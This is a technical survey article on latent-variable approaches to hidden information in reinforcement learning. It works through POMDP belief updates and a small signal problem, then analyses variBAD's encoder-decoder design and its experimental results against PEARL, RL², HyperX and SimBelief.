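# Latent-variable models of hidden environments and other agents in reinforcement learning: variBAD, opponent modelling and options compared

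## Hidden information, beliefs and latent variables

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At every step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action, and its return is the total reward over one run, or episode. The simplest mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which each observation contains everything about the present that affects the future. Chess fits this description well enough, but poker doesn't because the other players' cards are hidden, and driving doesn't because no sensor detects where the car ahead is about to turn.

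Designers can handle information the agent lacks in two broad ways. They can add a latent variable, a quantity that never appears in the data, to the agent's model and train a network to infer it. Or they can give the agent a memory and train it only to maximize return, so that it learns what to remember from that training alone. Both approaches are based on the same theory of acting under uncertainty.

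### States the agent cannot see

The standard model here is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations but never sees the state itself. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP as an extension of an MDP. The MDP has states $s$, actions $a$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ giving the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. The POMDP adds a set of possible observations and a function $O(s',a,o)$ giving the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has just led to state $s'$.

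One example is a robot in an office building where many corridor junctions look alike. A policy that reacts only to the current observation must do the same thing at every junction that looks the same, even if the goal lies in a different direction. Choosing randomly among actions helps a little, because the robot then sometimes does the right thing and can break out of loops. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) gives a small POMDP whose optimal policy needs either some memory or some randomness.

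Remembering the entire history would be enough, but the history grows at every step. The usual summary of it is the belief $b$, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything the agent has observed and done. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum is a prediction that moves the old probabilities to the states the action might have led to. The factor $O$ then weights each state by how likely it makes the observation, and the denominator rescales the result to sum to one. Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with a row of four cells, in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent starts with a belief of one third in each ordinary cell. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west. It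 does not see the goal, which rules out the third cell, so its belief becomes 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for cells one, two and four.

A correct belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that no further detail of the past would help the agent predict or choose better. If we treat the belief as the state, the POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP, called the belief MDP. The agent always knows its state in this MDP, but there are infinitely many states. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the agent appears to earn reward merely for believing that it is somewhere good. This does no harm as long as the belief comes from a true model of the world, but a learned belief may be faulty and so lacks that protection.

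### A changing state, a fixed task, another agent

The robot's position changes as it moves, so the robot must keep updating its belief about where it is. In other problems, the hidden information stays the same throughout the task. For example, a video game may generate a new level for each episode, or a robot may have to find out which of many possible goals its operator has in mind. A problem like this, where the agent doesn't know the fixed rules of its own task, is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP).

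*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that begins with a prior $b_0 = p(R,T)$ over reward and transition functions. The agent updates this to a posterior as it gains experience, and chooses actions based on both the visible state and its current belief. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return in this enlarged problem, where the belief is part of the state. It explores only as far as exploring raises expected return within the time available, so an agent with one step left has no reason to learn anything.

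A partially observable stochastic game has several agents, each with its own observations, actions and reward function. In the version that *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) studies, the state is hidden from all agents, and none of them sees the others' observations or actions. As *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) explains, there may be no single best outcome, because each agent's return depends on every agent's policy and their interests can conflict. The usual goal is instead a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest. Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, gave an algorithm for these games that finds an optimal solution when all agents have the same payoffs.

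For one player, the game can be reduced to a POMDP if the other agents follow fixed policies. Their policies and private memories become part of the hidden state, and the player can hold a belief over them. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) describes how early methods assumed fixed behaviour to avoid having to track changes, while later ones allow for more adaptation. The hardest case is an agent that builds models of its own, since it may be modelling the player too. Albrecht and Stone also explain that "opponent modelling" often covers teammates, and that the word "opponent" comes from early work, much of which concerned competitive games such as chess.

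### The signal problem

For example, suppose an agent faces two exits. One gives a reward of +1 and the other −1, and either arrangement is equally likely. Before leaving, the agent may request as many signals as it likes, each of which reduces its reward by 0.05. Each signal indicates the good exit with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The episode ends when the agent leaves. This signal problem is a small BAMDP because the hidden fact is a reward function that stays fixed.

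Let $b$ be the probability that the left exit is the good one. After a signal for left,

$$b' = \frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b + 0.2\,(1-b)}$$

Each signal for left multiplies the odds of left by four, and each signal for right divides them by four. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so six signals for left and four for right give the agent the same belief as two for left. A lead of $k$ signals gives odds of $4^k$ to 1, or a belief $b_k = 4^k/(4^k+1)$ in the favoured exit. That is 0.80 for a lead of one, 0.941 for two and 0.985 for three.

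To decide how large a lead to wait for, we can compute the expected return of the rule "leave as soon as the lead reaches $k$". Leaving at belief $b_k$ gives an average reward of $2b_k - 1$. Each signal moves the count towards the truth by $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ on average. The count finishes at $k$ in favour of the truth with probability $b_k$ and at $k$ against it otherwise, so the expected number of signals is $k(2b_k-1)/0.6$. Subtracting the penalty for these signals gives an expected return of $(2b_k-1)(1-k/12)$.

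| Lead at which the agent leaves | Belief in the favoured exit | Average payoff at the exit | Average number of signals | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.600 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.882 | 2.94 | 0.735 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.969 | 4.85 | 0.727 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 6.61 | 0.661 |

The Bayes-optimal policy is to leave at a lead of two, though only by a small margin. To show this, it is enough to check that no single departure from the policy increases the expected return at any lead. At a lead of one, carrying on is worth 0.785 and leaving is worth 0.60, so the agent should carry on. At a lead of two, one more signal contradicts the others with probability 0.235. The agent would then drop back to a lead of one and resume buying, which is worth 0.185 more than leaving at that point. The extra signal is therefore worth 0.235 × 0.185, or about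 0.044, which is less than its cost of 0.05. At a lead of three or more, one more signal cannot change what the agent does next, so it is worth nothing.

The problem resembles the tiger problem in Kaelbling and colleagues, where one door hides a tiger (−100) and the other a reward (+10), and listening gives a reward of −1 and is right 85% of the time. The optimal long-run policy is again to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. When listening is right only 65% of the time, the required lead rises to five.

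Policies that forget earlier signals do worse on the signal problem. An agent that sees only its latest signal can never be more than 80% sure, so its best policy is to get one signal and follow it, which earns 0.55. An agent that sees its last two signals and leaves when they agree earns 0.70. To earn the full 0.735, an agent needs to keep a running count of the signals.

### Posterior sampling

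Computing a Bayes-optimal policy is usually too hard. A popular shortcut is posterior sampling (also called Thompson sampling), in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its belief, acts as if it were true, and draws again later. This takes much less computation because planning for one known task is an ordinary MDP problem.

It fails on the signal problem because it never buys a signal. Suppose the agent draws the hypothesis "left is good". If that were certain, the left exit would pay +1 at once, while a signal would cost 0.05 and report something already known. The agent therefore exits left immediately, and it exits right just as quickly if it draws the other hypothesis. It is wrong half the time, so its expected return is 0, against 0.735. The agent's belief is correct throughout, but it loses return by acting as if the sampled hypothesis were certain, which gives information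 no value.

Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) give a similar example in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*. One of $k$ actions gives a reward of 1, the rest give none, and an extra action with a reward below 1 reveals which one is best. Thompson sampling never picks the extra action, so it eliminates the candidates one at a time. They argue that the method does well where trying the most promising actions is also the best way to learn.

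How often the agent redraws its hypothesis also matters. In another of their examples, a reward lies at one end of a corridor, $N$ steps to the left or right, and the agent does not know which. An agent that keeps one hypothesis for a whole episode walks to one end and learns where the reward is. An agent that redraws at every step moves back and forth near the middle, and needs at least $2^N$ episodes on average to get its first reward.

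If the agent met the same exits again, posterior sampling would incur its loss on the signal problem only in the first episode, because the payoff from that episode would reveal the good exit. How serious that loss is depends on how much the first attempt matters.

Small changes to the signal problem produce the other kinds of hidden information. Suppose the exits swap places with probability 0.1 before each new signal. The hidden state can then change, and a belief of 0.80 falls to 0.74 before the next signal arrives. Older signals are less informative than recent ones, so a plain count of signals is no longer enough to compute the belief. Or suppose the signals come from a guide who is equally likely to be a helper, right 80% of the time, or a saboteur, right 20% of the time. Ten signals for left in a row then fit "left exit, helper" and "right exit, saboteur" equally well. The belief about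 the exit stays at 0.5 however many signals the agent receives, unless it can learn in some other way which kind of guide it has.

### Why exact beliefs do not scale

A single number describes the belief in the signal problem, but larger problems need far more. *Approximate Planning for Factored POMDPs using Belief State Simplification* (2013) notes that if the hidden state consists of $n$ yes-or-no facts, an arbitrary belief over it takes $2^n - 1$ numbers. That is about a million numbers for twenty facts and a billion for thirty. Storing a separate probability for each fact takes only $n$ numbers, but it loses every connection between the facts. In the guide example, the agent would lose everything it has learned, because all it has learned is the connection between the exit and the guide.

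Planning is harder still. A complete plan for $t$ steps is a tree that specifies the first action and then an action after each possible sequence of observations. With three actions and two observations, as in the signal problem, there are 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Exact algorithms discard most of these early, because at every belief some other plan is at least as good. Even so, Kaelbling and colleagues reported that their own method became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. Theory suggests that no exact method will be efficient in general. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) gives the standard results that exact planning is PSPACE-hard over a finite horizon and undecidable over an infinite one. Researchers believe PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and undecidability means that no algorithm can solve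 every case.

One approximation, QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step. On the signal problem, it would value buying a signal at 0.95, because it assumes the good exit will be known immediately afterwards, and it would keep buying until the lead reached three. This policy earns a respectable 0.727, but QMDP buys signals because of its false assumption, not because they are informative. It would keep buying them forever even if they were pure noise.

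These methods also need the functions $T$ and $O$, or at least a simulator. Zintgraf and colleagues list this among three obstacles in the Bayes-adaptive case: the agent typically does not know the form of the true rules, updating the belief is often intractable, and planning is typically intractable even with a correct belief.

### Latent variables, encoders and decoders

Variational inference, a family of methods for approximating probability distributions, replaces the exact belief with a learned one. Let $x$ be the data, for instance a sequence of observations, actions and rewards, and let $z$ be a latent variable that represents whatever is hidden. A decoder network $p(x \mid z)$ predicts the data from $z$. An encoder network $q(z \mid x)$ maps the data to a distribution over $z$, often by outputting the mean and spread of a bell curve. Once trained, the encoder produces its estimate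 in a single pass, without summing over possible worlds.

Ideally, training would maximise $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the model gives to the data. Computing this means averaging over every possible $z$, which is usually out of the question. Training instead maximises a quantity that can never exceed it, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

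The expectation on the right is the reconstruction term. It is high when the decoder can predict the data well from values of $z$ drawn from the encoder. The last term penalises the encoder when its output differs from the prior $p(z)$, the distribution the model assumes before any data are observed. This penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The gap between the two sides equals the divergence between the encoder's output and the true posterior, so the two sides are equal when the encoder outputs the true posterior exactly.

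The signal problem gives a numerical example of this balance. Let $x$ be one signal for left and $z$ the good exit. The signal had probability 0.5, so $\log p(x) = -0.693$. An encoder that reports the correct probability of 0.80 for left scores −0.500 on reconstruction and has a penalty of 0.193, for a total of −0.693, which equals $\log p(x)$. An encoder that ignores the signal and reports 0.5 has no penalty but scores −0.916 on reconstruction. An encoder that reports certainty for left scores −0.223 on reconstruction, but its penalty of 0.693 also brings the total to −0.916, so in this example these two errors lower the total equally.

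An agent's encoder has to work online, using only the part of the episode seen so far, and variBAD adapts the ELBO accordingly. However, the ELBO measures only prediction. The decoder may have to predict rewards, but earning more reward does not in itself raise the ELBO. Knowing a yes-or-no fact can improve the expected log-probability of the data by at most 0.693 nats, however much return depends on that fact. A decoder that must predict camera images may gain more from predicting the wallpaper accurately. A good belief also does not by itself make an agent give up reward to get information. For that, the policy has to take the belief as input and learn how uncertainty reduces return.

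### Memory without a model

A recurrent policy has no decoder and no decoder loss. Its network carries a vector of numbers from step to step, updates it with each new observation, and chooses actions from it, and the network is trained only to increase return. Such a policy can in principle be optimal without representing any probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues showed that their solution to the tiger problem reduces to a small graph in which the agent keeps track only of its current node and follows an arrow to the next one after each observation. The signal problem needs only three nodes: level, left one ahead, and right one ahead, so training for return would only have to produce a network that keeps this count.

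Options provide a coarser kind of memory. An option is a sub-policy that stays active for several steps until its stopping rule ends it. One option here might be "buy a signal, leave by the left exit if the signal is left, and otherwise stop". While that option is active, the choice of option stores the fact that left is one ahead. Some training methods treat the active option as the hidden state of a hidden Markov model, a chain of unseen states that generates the visible data.

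The choice between modelling and memory is old. Kaelbling and colleagues ended their 1998 paper by contrasting two approaches for an agent with no model of its world. It could learn a POMDP and then solve it, or learn the model and policy together, which might avoid distinctions that make no difference to good behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) criticises purely recurrent policies because they typically do not plan to gather information, since they do not represent uncertainty explicitly. Such behaviour can still arise through meta-training, which means training across many sampled tasks. Yet in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2022) found that carefully tuned recurrent policies beat more specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments. The theory defines what an ideal agent should know, but leaves open whether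 designers should give inference its own component and loss or leave it to training for return.

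## variBAD: inferring an unknown task

VariBAD, short for variational Bayes-adaptive deep reinforcement learning, trains an agent for a family of related tasks, such as reaching a goal whose position varies between tasks. Zintgraf and colleagues assume that a designer can sample as many training tasks as needed from a distribution $p(M)$. The tasks share their states and actions but differ in their reward or transition functions. After meta-training on these samples, the agent faces a new task from the same distribution and is evaluated on the return it collects while still identifying the task.

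VariBAD replaces the exact belief over reward and transition functions with a distribution over a vector $m$, usually five numbers long, and trains a network to produce that distribution from experience.

### Three networks

The method rests on the assumption that a few numbers are enough to describe how one task differs from another. For task $i$,

$$R_i(r_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \approx R(r_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,s_{t+1};\,m_i), \qquad T_i(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) \approx T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t;\,m_i)$$

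All tasks share the functions $R$ and $T$ on the right, which may be large neural networks, so the agent only has to estimate $m$ to learn about a new task. The designer never supplies the correct value of $m$, even during training. Unlike variBAD, a similar method by Humplik and colleagues (2019) trains its belief on privileged information, such as a description of the task.

The encoder is a recurrent network. After every step it receives the latest action, reward and state, updates its memory, and outputs a mean and a variance for each component of $m$. These define a Gaussian distribution $q(m\mid\tau_{:t})$, where $\tau_{:t} = (s_0,a_0,r_1,s_1,\ldots,s_t)$ is the history of states, actions and rewards up to step $t$. In the smallest experiment, the memory holds 64 numbers and the encoder outputs five means and five variances.

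The decoder consists of two functions, $R$ and $T$. It takes a state, an action and a value of $m$ drawn from the encoder's Gaussian, and predicts the reward and the next state.

The policy takes the current state and the encoder's means and variances as input, and outputs an action. This copies the structure of a BAMDP, but without any planning. The policy has to learn by ordinary reinforcement learning, across thousands of sampled tasks, what to do at each combination of state and belief.

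### The objective

Let $H^+$ be the total number of steps the agent spends in one task, possibly spread over several episodes. At step $t$ the encoder and decoder maximise

$$\mathrm{ELBO}_t = \mathbb{E}_{q(m\mid\tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(\tau_{:H^+}\mid m)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(m\mid\tau_{:t})\,\big\|\,q(m\mid\tau_{:t-1})\big)$$

The reconstruction term covers the entire trajectory, and it splits into one prediction for each reward and each state:

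$$\log p(\tau_{:H^+}\mid m) = \log p(s_0\mid m) + \sum_{i=0}^{H^+-1}\Big[\log p(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,m) + \log p(r_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,s_{i+1},m)\Big]$$

The decoder takes the actions as given and doesn't predict them, because they come from the policy and not from the task.

The other term compares the encoder's new Gaussian with the one it produced a step earlier, or, at the start, with a standard Gaussian (mean 0 and variance 1 in every component). It therefore penalises each change in the encoder's estimate in proportion to the size of the change, but adds no penalty for staying certain once there is good reason to be. Zintgraf and colleagues liken this to Bayesian filtering, where the posterior from one step becomes the prior for the next. The likeness is loose, because a true filter would update the old posterior using only the newest observation, while variBAD's decoder has to account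 for the whole trajectory at every step.

In the longer 2021 version of the paper, Zintgraf and colleagues compared this choice with the standard alternative, a penalty that always refers back to the initial Gaussian. With that fixed prior, the encoder's variance rose sharply after the agent had found the goal, when it should have fallen almost to zero, because the penalty kept pulling the estimate back towards the initial Gaussian. Return was much lower on one of the three test problems, a navigation task with sparse rewards. Removing the penalty reduced return less, but the variance collapsed and the encoder gave each trajectory its own precise code, which is a form of overfitting.

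The full objective adds the expected return $J$ of the policy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{p(M)}\Big[J + \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{H^+}\mathrm{ELBO}_t\Big]$$

The sum over $t$ forces the encoder to produce a usable estimate at every stage, from no experience to a complete run. When runs are long, training uses a random subset of the steps. The weight $\lambda$ balances prediction against return, though in practice variBAD does not need it.

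### Encoding the past, predicting the future

Since the encoder must work online, it receives only the past. In training, the decoder can also be scored on later steps, because the whole run has been recorded. If the decoder had to reproduce only what the encoder had already received, $m$ could merely summarize the past. Scoring it on later steps as well trains the encoder to capture what the past implies about places the agent has not yet visited.

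In Zintgraf and colleagues' 2021 experiments on a small grid with a hidden goal, an encoder and decoder trained only on the past predicted no reward anywhere until the agent found the goal. This prediction minimised the loss because it was correct for every visited cell and the loss did not include unvisited ones. Training on only the next step also gave weak predictions and lower return. Training on only the future gave good return, but the decoder predicted rewards in cells the agent had already found empty, since the agent seldom went back to them and errors there added little to the loss. Training on both past and future removed these faults.

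Scoring an encoder on data it has not received can make it overconfident, as in the signal problem. Suppose $m$ specifies only which exit is good and the decoder is accurate. After one signal for left, the correct belief that the left exit is good is 0.80, but with nine more signals to come, the encoder that maximises the ELBO would output 0.997. The expected reconstruction term is higher for the more likely exit, and this advantage grows with each future signal, while the penalty for certainty can never exceed 0.693. With nine signals left, the advantage is large enough that near certainty maximises the ELBO.

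A learned decoder can avoid this problem, because $m$ does not have to represent a single exit. It can instead represent "left, with probability 0.8". The decoder would then predict left with probability 0.68 for each later signal and score −0.627 on average, against −0.667 for a decoder that assumes left is certain. So the encoder's mean may carry some of the agent's uncertainty, and its variance need not match that of a true posterior. This need not hurt the policy, which learns from experience what the encoder's outputs imply and can use any one-to-one function of the belief as well as the belief itself. In the grid, the decoder's predicted probabilities were slightly too high, yet the agent searched almost perfectly.

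### Keeping return out of the encoder

Although the objective covers all the networks jointly, Zintgraf and colleagues alternate between updating the encoder and decoder on the ELBO and updating the policy on return. The policy takes the encoder's output as part of its observation. They do not backpropagate the gradient of return into the encoder, so the encoder is not trained directly to increase return.

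One reason is speed. VariBAD usually trains its policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which reuses each batch of experience for several updates. If the policy's loss also trained the encoder, the encoder would have to process the whole history again for each update. In two tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, passing the policy's gradient into the encoder made training about 66% slower. It raised return marginally in one task and lowered it a good deal in the other, depending on the relative weight of the two losses.

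Training the encoder and decoder separately from the policy also lets them use different data. PPO can learn only from runs by the current policy, but older runs still show how the tasks work, so the encoder and decoder train on a larger store of past trajectories.

*Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran, 2025) gives further arguments for the separation. Gradients of return are noisy, and would make the belief unstable while the policy is learning from it. They might also tie $m$ to the current policy's behaviour, so that $m$ no longer described the task. These reasons are sensible, but the ant results are mixed enough that the choice looks like a practical one. The separation also has a drawback, because training on the ELBO alone does not steer the encoder towards the useful facts about the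 task.

After meta-training, variBAD discards the decoder. The decoder was there to train the encoder to extract information about the task, and the policy uses only the encoder's means and variances. Adapting to a new task therefore takes one pass through the encoder and one through the policy at each step, without updating any weights. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that a decoder could also be used at run time to plan ahead, or to detect from very poor predictions that a task lies outside the training distribution, but they did not pursue either use.

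### A whole posterior or one sample

PEARL, which Rakelly and colleagues published in 2019, also trains an encoder to produce a Gaussian over a task variable, but it gives the policy only a single value drawn from that Gaussian at the start of an episode. This is close to posterior sampling and has the same weakness on the signal problem. Agents with beliefs of 0.80 and 0.985 in the left exit will both usually draw "left", and that sample alone doesn't contain enough information for any policy to determine that the less certain agent should buy another signal. VariBAD's policy receives the means and variances, so it can learn to act differently in the two cases.

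Zintgraf and colleagues compared variBAD with PEARL on a navigation task in which the goal lies somewhere on a semicircle of radius 1, and the agent receives reward only within 0.2 of it. VariBAD learned the sensible strategy of walking along the arc and found the goal quickly. PEARL walked to one guessed point per episode and needed many more episodes. In a task where a simulated two-legged "cheetah" must run either left or right, PEARL sometimes ran the wrong way for two whole episodes, even though it could have detected the mistake from the rewards almost at once.

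PEARL learns off-policy, so it can train its policy on old data and needs far fewer environment steps for meta-training than variBAD. Its encoder treats the history as an unordered set of transitions and needs no recurrence. This makes it faster to run but, as Soufi Enavati and colleagues point out, unsuited to tasks where the order of events matters. On the cheetah task, meta-training took roughly 24 hours for PEARL and 48 for variBAD. PEARL's advantages come mostly from its learning algorithm and encoder, and one could in principle combine them with a policy that takes the full posterior as input. Dorfman and colleagues (2020) have since trained variBAD off-policy with good results.

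### The gridworld

The clearest evidence comes from a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, and the goal is in a random cell that is not next to the start. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step on the goal and −0.1 for every other step, so reaching the goal one step sooner adds 1.1 to the total. After 15 steps the agent returns to the start, but the goal stays in the same cell. Zintgraf and colleagues gave the agent four such episodes in a row per goal during training and six during testing, and they repeated the training with 20 different random seeds.

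This problem is small enough to work out the ideal behaviour by hand. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells without revisiting any, and from the second episode on it matches, on average, an agent that already knows the goal. Posterior sampling picks a possible cell, takes the shortest path there and then picks another. It revisits the same cells many times and needs all six episodes to match the informed agent. VariBAD matched the informed agent's return from the third episode.

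Only 4 of the 20 runs produced the exact Bayes-optimal policy. The others came very close, but the cells they left unsearched after the first episode did not all lie on a single shortest path from the start, so the second episode's search was slightly longer.

The main baseline in this experiment was RL², a recurrent policy introduced independently by Duan et al. and Wang et al. in 2016. Its network receives the previous action and reward at each step, so it amounts to variBAD without the decoder and the ELBO. RL² also came close to the Bayes-optimal return, although none of its 20 runs matched the Bayes-optimal policy exactly. The gap widened after the fourth episode, when the runs went past the length used in training. RL²'s return fell, probably because its memory of 128 numbers drifted, while variBAD's estimate had settled and remained stable.

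So the agent hardly needed the decoder to behave well on this problem, but the decoder did make the agent's belief easy to inspect. Zintgraf and colleagues could watch the predicted chance of reward in each cell drop to zero as the agent ruled that cell out.

### Simulated robots

The next experiments used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the agent controls the joints of a simulated body. The original paper had four tasks: an ant that had to run forwards or backwards, a cheetah that had to do the same, a cheetah that had to run at an unknown speed, and a walker whose physical parameters varied. The 2021 version added a humanoid and an ant with an unknown goal position, and used ten seeds instead of five. Episodes in the original experiments lasted 200 steps. Zintgraf and colleagues trained variBAD and RL² on two episodes at a time but cared mainly about the first, in which the agent has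 to identify the task and perform it at once.

The main result, shown in return curves, is that only variBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, while PEARL began to do well in the third. The baselines E-MAML and ProMP did poorly at first because they adapt by changing the policy's weights after collecting data, typically from about 20 episodes. In the 2021 experiments, variBAD beat RL² on five of the six tasks and matched it on the cheetah with unknown speed. On several tasks, it came close to an agent given the task description as input.

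This is good evidence that variBAD adapts fast, but weaker evidence that it explores well. The rewards in these tasks are dense, so nearly every step gives informative feedback, and three of the six tasks only require telling forwards from backwards. A few steps are therefore enough to identify the task, and on the cheetah the encoder's estimate did settle that quickly. The comparison with PEARL, E-MAML and ProMP also favours variBAD, because those methods were not designed to maximise return in the first episode.

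The comparison with RL² is more informative because the two methods have the same aim and similar networks. RL² learned more slowly and less steadily, and took about 60 hours on the cheetah direction task against variBAD's 48. When the cheetah's target speed was unknown, RL²'s return dropped at the start of each new episode. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that once the cheetah is running at the right speed, its own speed reveals the task, so training a network only for return does little to make it keep that information in memory. The information is then lost when the reset brings the speed back to almost zero. VariBAD's loss trains the encoder to keep representing the task whether or not the policy currently needs it. Zintgraf and colleagues also say that details of their RL² implementation may have caused the drop, as other researchers did not see it. Their caution was wise, given how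 much better recurrent policies did in later work with careful tuning.

Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, was a harder test. In its ML1 benchmark, the arm must reach a hidden target position, push an object to it, or pick up an object and place it there. The success rates below come from Zintgraf and colleagues, who took the figures for the other methods from the 2019 Meta-World paper.

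| Method | Episode tested | Reach | Push | Pick-Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 10 | 48% | 74% | 12% |
| PEARL | 10 | 38% | 71% | 28% |
| RL² | 10 | 45% | 87% | 24% |
| variBAD | 1 | 100% | 100% | 29% |

VariBAD solved two of the tasks completely in its first episode but did not fully solve the others even after ten. The 29% for Pick-Place is an average over 20 runs. Six of them learned the task and must have succeeded almost every time to produce that average, while the other 14 learned nothing.

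### Where variBAD falls short

VariBAD assumes that the task stays fixed. One value of $m$ has to account for the whole trajectory, and the objective encourages the encoder to settle on one value. In the version of the signal problem where the exits swap places, no constant description of the good exit could account for the signals both before and after a swap. A recurrent encoder might still learn to discount old signals, but the decoder's loss would not train it to do so. The same problem arises when the hidden fact is another agent that changes its behaviour, and researchers have since used variBAD as a baseline in that setting.

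VariBAD also assumes that new tasks resemble the training tasks. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes this as the general setting of the field, in which training and test tasks come from a single distribution and usually have the same observations and length. When a task falls outside that distribution, variBAD can fail because the encoder infers the task incorrectly, or because the policy receives a combination of means and variances that did not occur in training.

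Soufi Enavati and colleagues measured the effect on Meta-World's ML-10 benchmark, which has ten training tasks and five quite different test tasks. VariBAD's average success rate was 45% on the training tasks and 10% on the test tasks. It never succeeded at placing an object on a shelf or pulling a lever. The best method in the comparison, a descendant of variBAD that also trains the policy on made-up task vectors, reached only 24% on the test tasks, so the whole approach shares this weakness.

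The ELBO does not depend on return, and this also seems to matter in practice. In all their MuJoCo experiments, Zintgraf and colleagues dropped state prediction and kept only reward prediction because this worked better, even for the walker, where tasks differ in how the body moves. Soufi Enavati and colleagues saw something similar with their own method, which replaces variBAD's recurrent encoder with a transformer that does not receive actions. Adding a state decoder reduced success on the ML-10 training tasks from 69% to 58%. They attribute this to the state decoder using actions that their encoder never receives, so the result applies only partly to variBAD.

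Predicting only rewards gives the encoder little to learn from when rewards are rare, which may explain the 14 failed Pick-Place runs. The encoder and decoder learn from whatever data the policy collects. If an untrained policy never happens to place the object on the target, the decoder can be perfectly accurate by predicting no reward for every task. The encoder then doesn't learn to tell tasks apart, and the policy gets no useful belief and no reward to learn from. Zintgraf and colleagues call this the meta-exploration problem. A Bayes-optimal policy would explore well in a new task, but the agent must first explore well enough during meta-training to learn such a policy. Lengthening the episodes from 150 to 200 steps helped somewhat.

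### HyperX: paying for exploration during meta-training

Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues responded in 2021 with HyperX, which keeps variBAD's networks and adds two bonuses to the reward during meta-training. Zhang and Qian summarise these bonuses in *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025). One is for reaching unfamiliar hyper-states, which are combinations of an environment state and a belief. The other is larger where the decoder's predictions are worse, which encourages the agent to collect data where its beliefs are still inaccurate.

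In the gridworld, the agent soon visits every cell during meta-training, so a bonus for new cells alone would run out. A bonus for new hyper-states counts beliefs as well as states, so it rewards the agent for reaching the top right corner both with no information and with half the grid ruled out. These situations call for different next moves, and rewarding both encourages the agent to practise different ways of searching. Because the belief is poor early in training, a bonus based on prediction error also helps.

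The bonuses make the agent more likely to find any reward during meta-training. They do not change its objective in a new task, where only the real reward counts.

### SimBelief: learning which tasks are alike

Zhang and Qian tackle sparse rewards from another side. They argue that variBAD treats each task too much in isolation, when a success in one task could teach the agent about all the similar ones. Their method, SimBelief, computes two beliefs from the same history. The "specific" belief resembles variBAD's, except that its decoder reconstructs only the past. The "latent" belief has to reflect how similar the current task is to others. For two tasks $i$ and $j$ with task variables $z_i$ and $z_j$, SimBelief defines a distance

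$$d(z_i,z_j) = |R_i - R_j| + W_2(T_i,T_j) + \|I_i - I_j\|_1$$

The first term is the difference in predicted reward. The second is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted next states, which measures how far one distribution must move to become the other. In the last term, $I$ is an inverse dynamics model, a network that predicts the action that led from one state to the next. A loss ties the distance between two latent beliefs to $d$, so that tasks with similar consequences get similar beliefs. The policy receives an equal mixture of the two beliefs.

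Zhang and Qian prove that a policy's expected returns in two tasks differ by at most $d$. If that held in practice, a policy that worked in one task would be a safe starting point for neighbouring tasks. However, the proof leaves out the discount factor and assumes that the task variable already contains enough information about how the tasks differ, so the result is better treated as motivation than as a guarantee.

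They tested SimBelief on six tasks with sparse rewards, three in MuJoCo and three with a simulated Panda robot arm. In the arm tasks, the reward is −1 at every step until the hand or the object is within five centimetres of the target. SimBelief outperformed variBAD, HyperX, RL² and PEARL, and the three methods in the variBAD family struggled most on the arm tasks. SimBelief also did better on tasks somewhat outside the training range, such as reaching goals on a semicircle of radius 1.2 after training on a radius of 1.

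The baselines differ from SimBelief in more than the belief, since SimBelief trains its policy off-policy and the original variBAD does not. Zhang and Qian's ablation is a fairer test because it switched off only the latent belief. Performance fell on all six tasks, with the largest drops on pushing and on picking and placing. This supports the idea that similarity between tasks helps. But they used only three seeds throughout, which is very few for problems where a method can fail completely in some runs and succeed in others. At variBAD's failure rate on Meta-World's Pick-Place, all three runs would fail about a third of the time.

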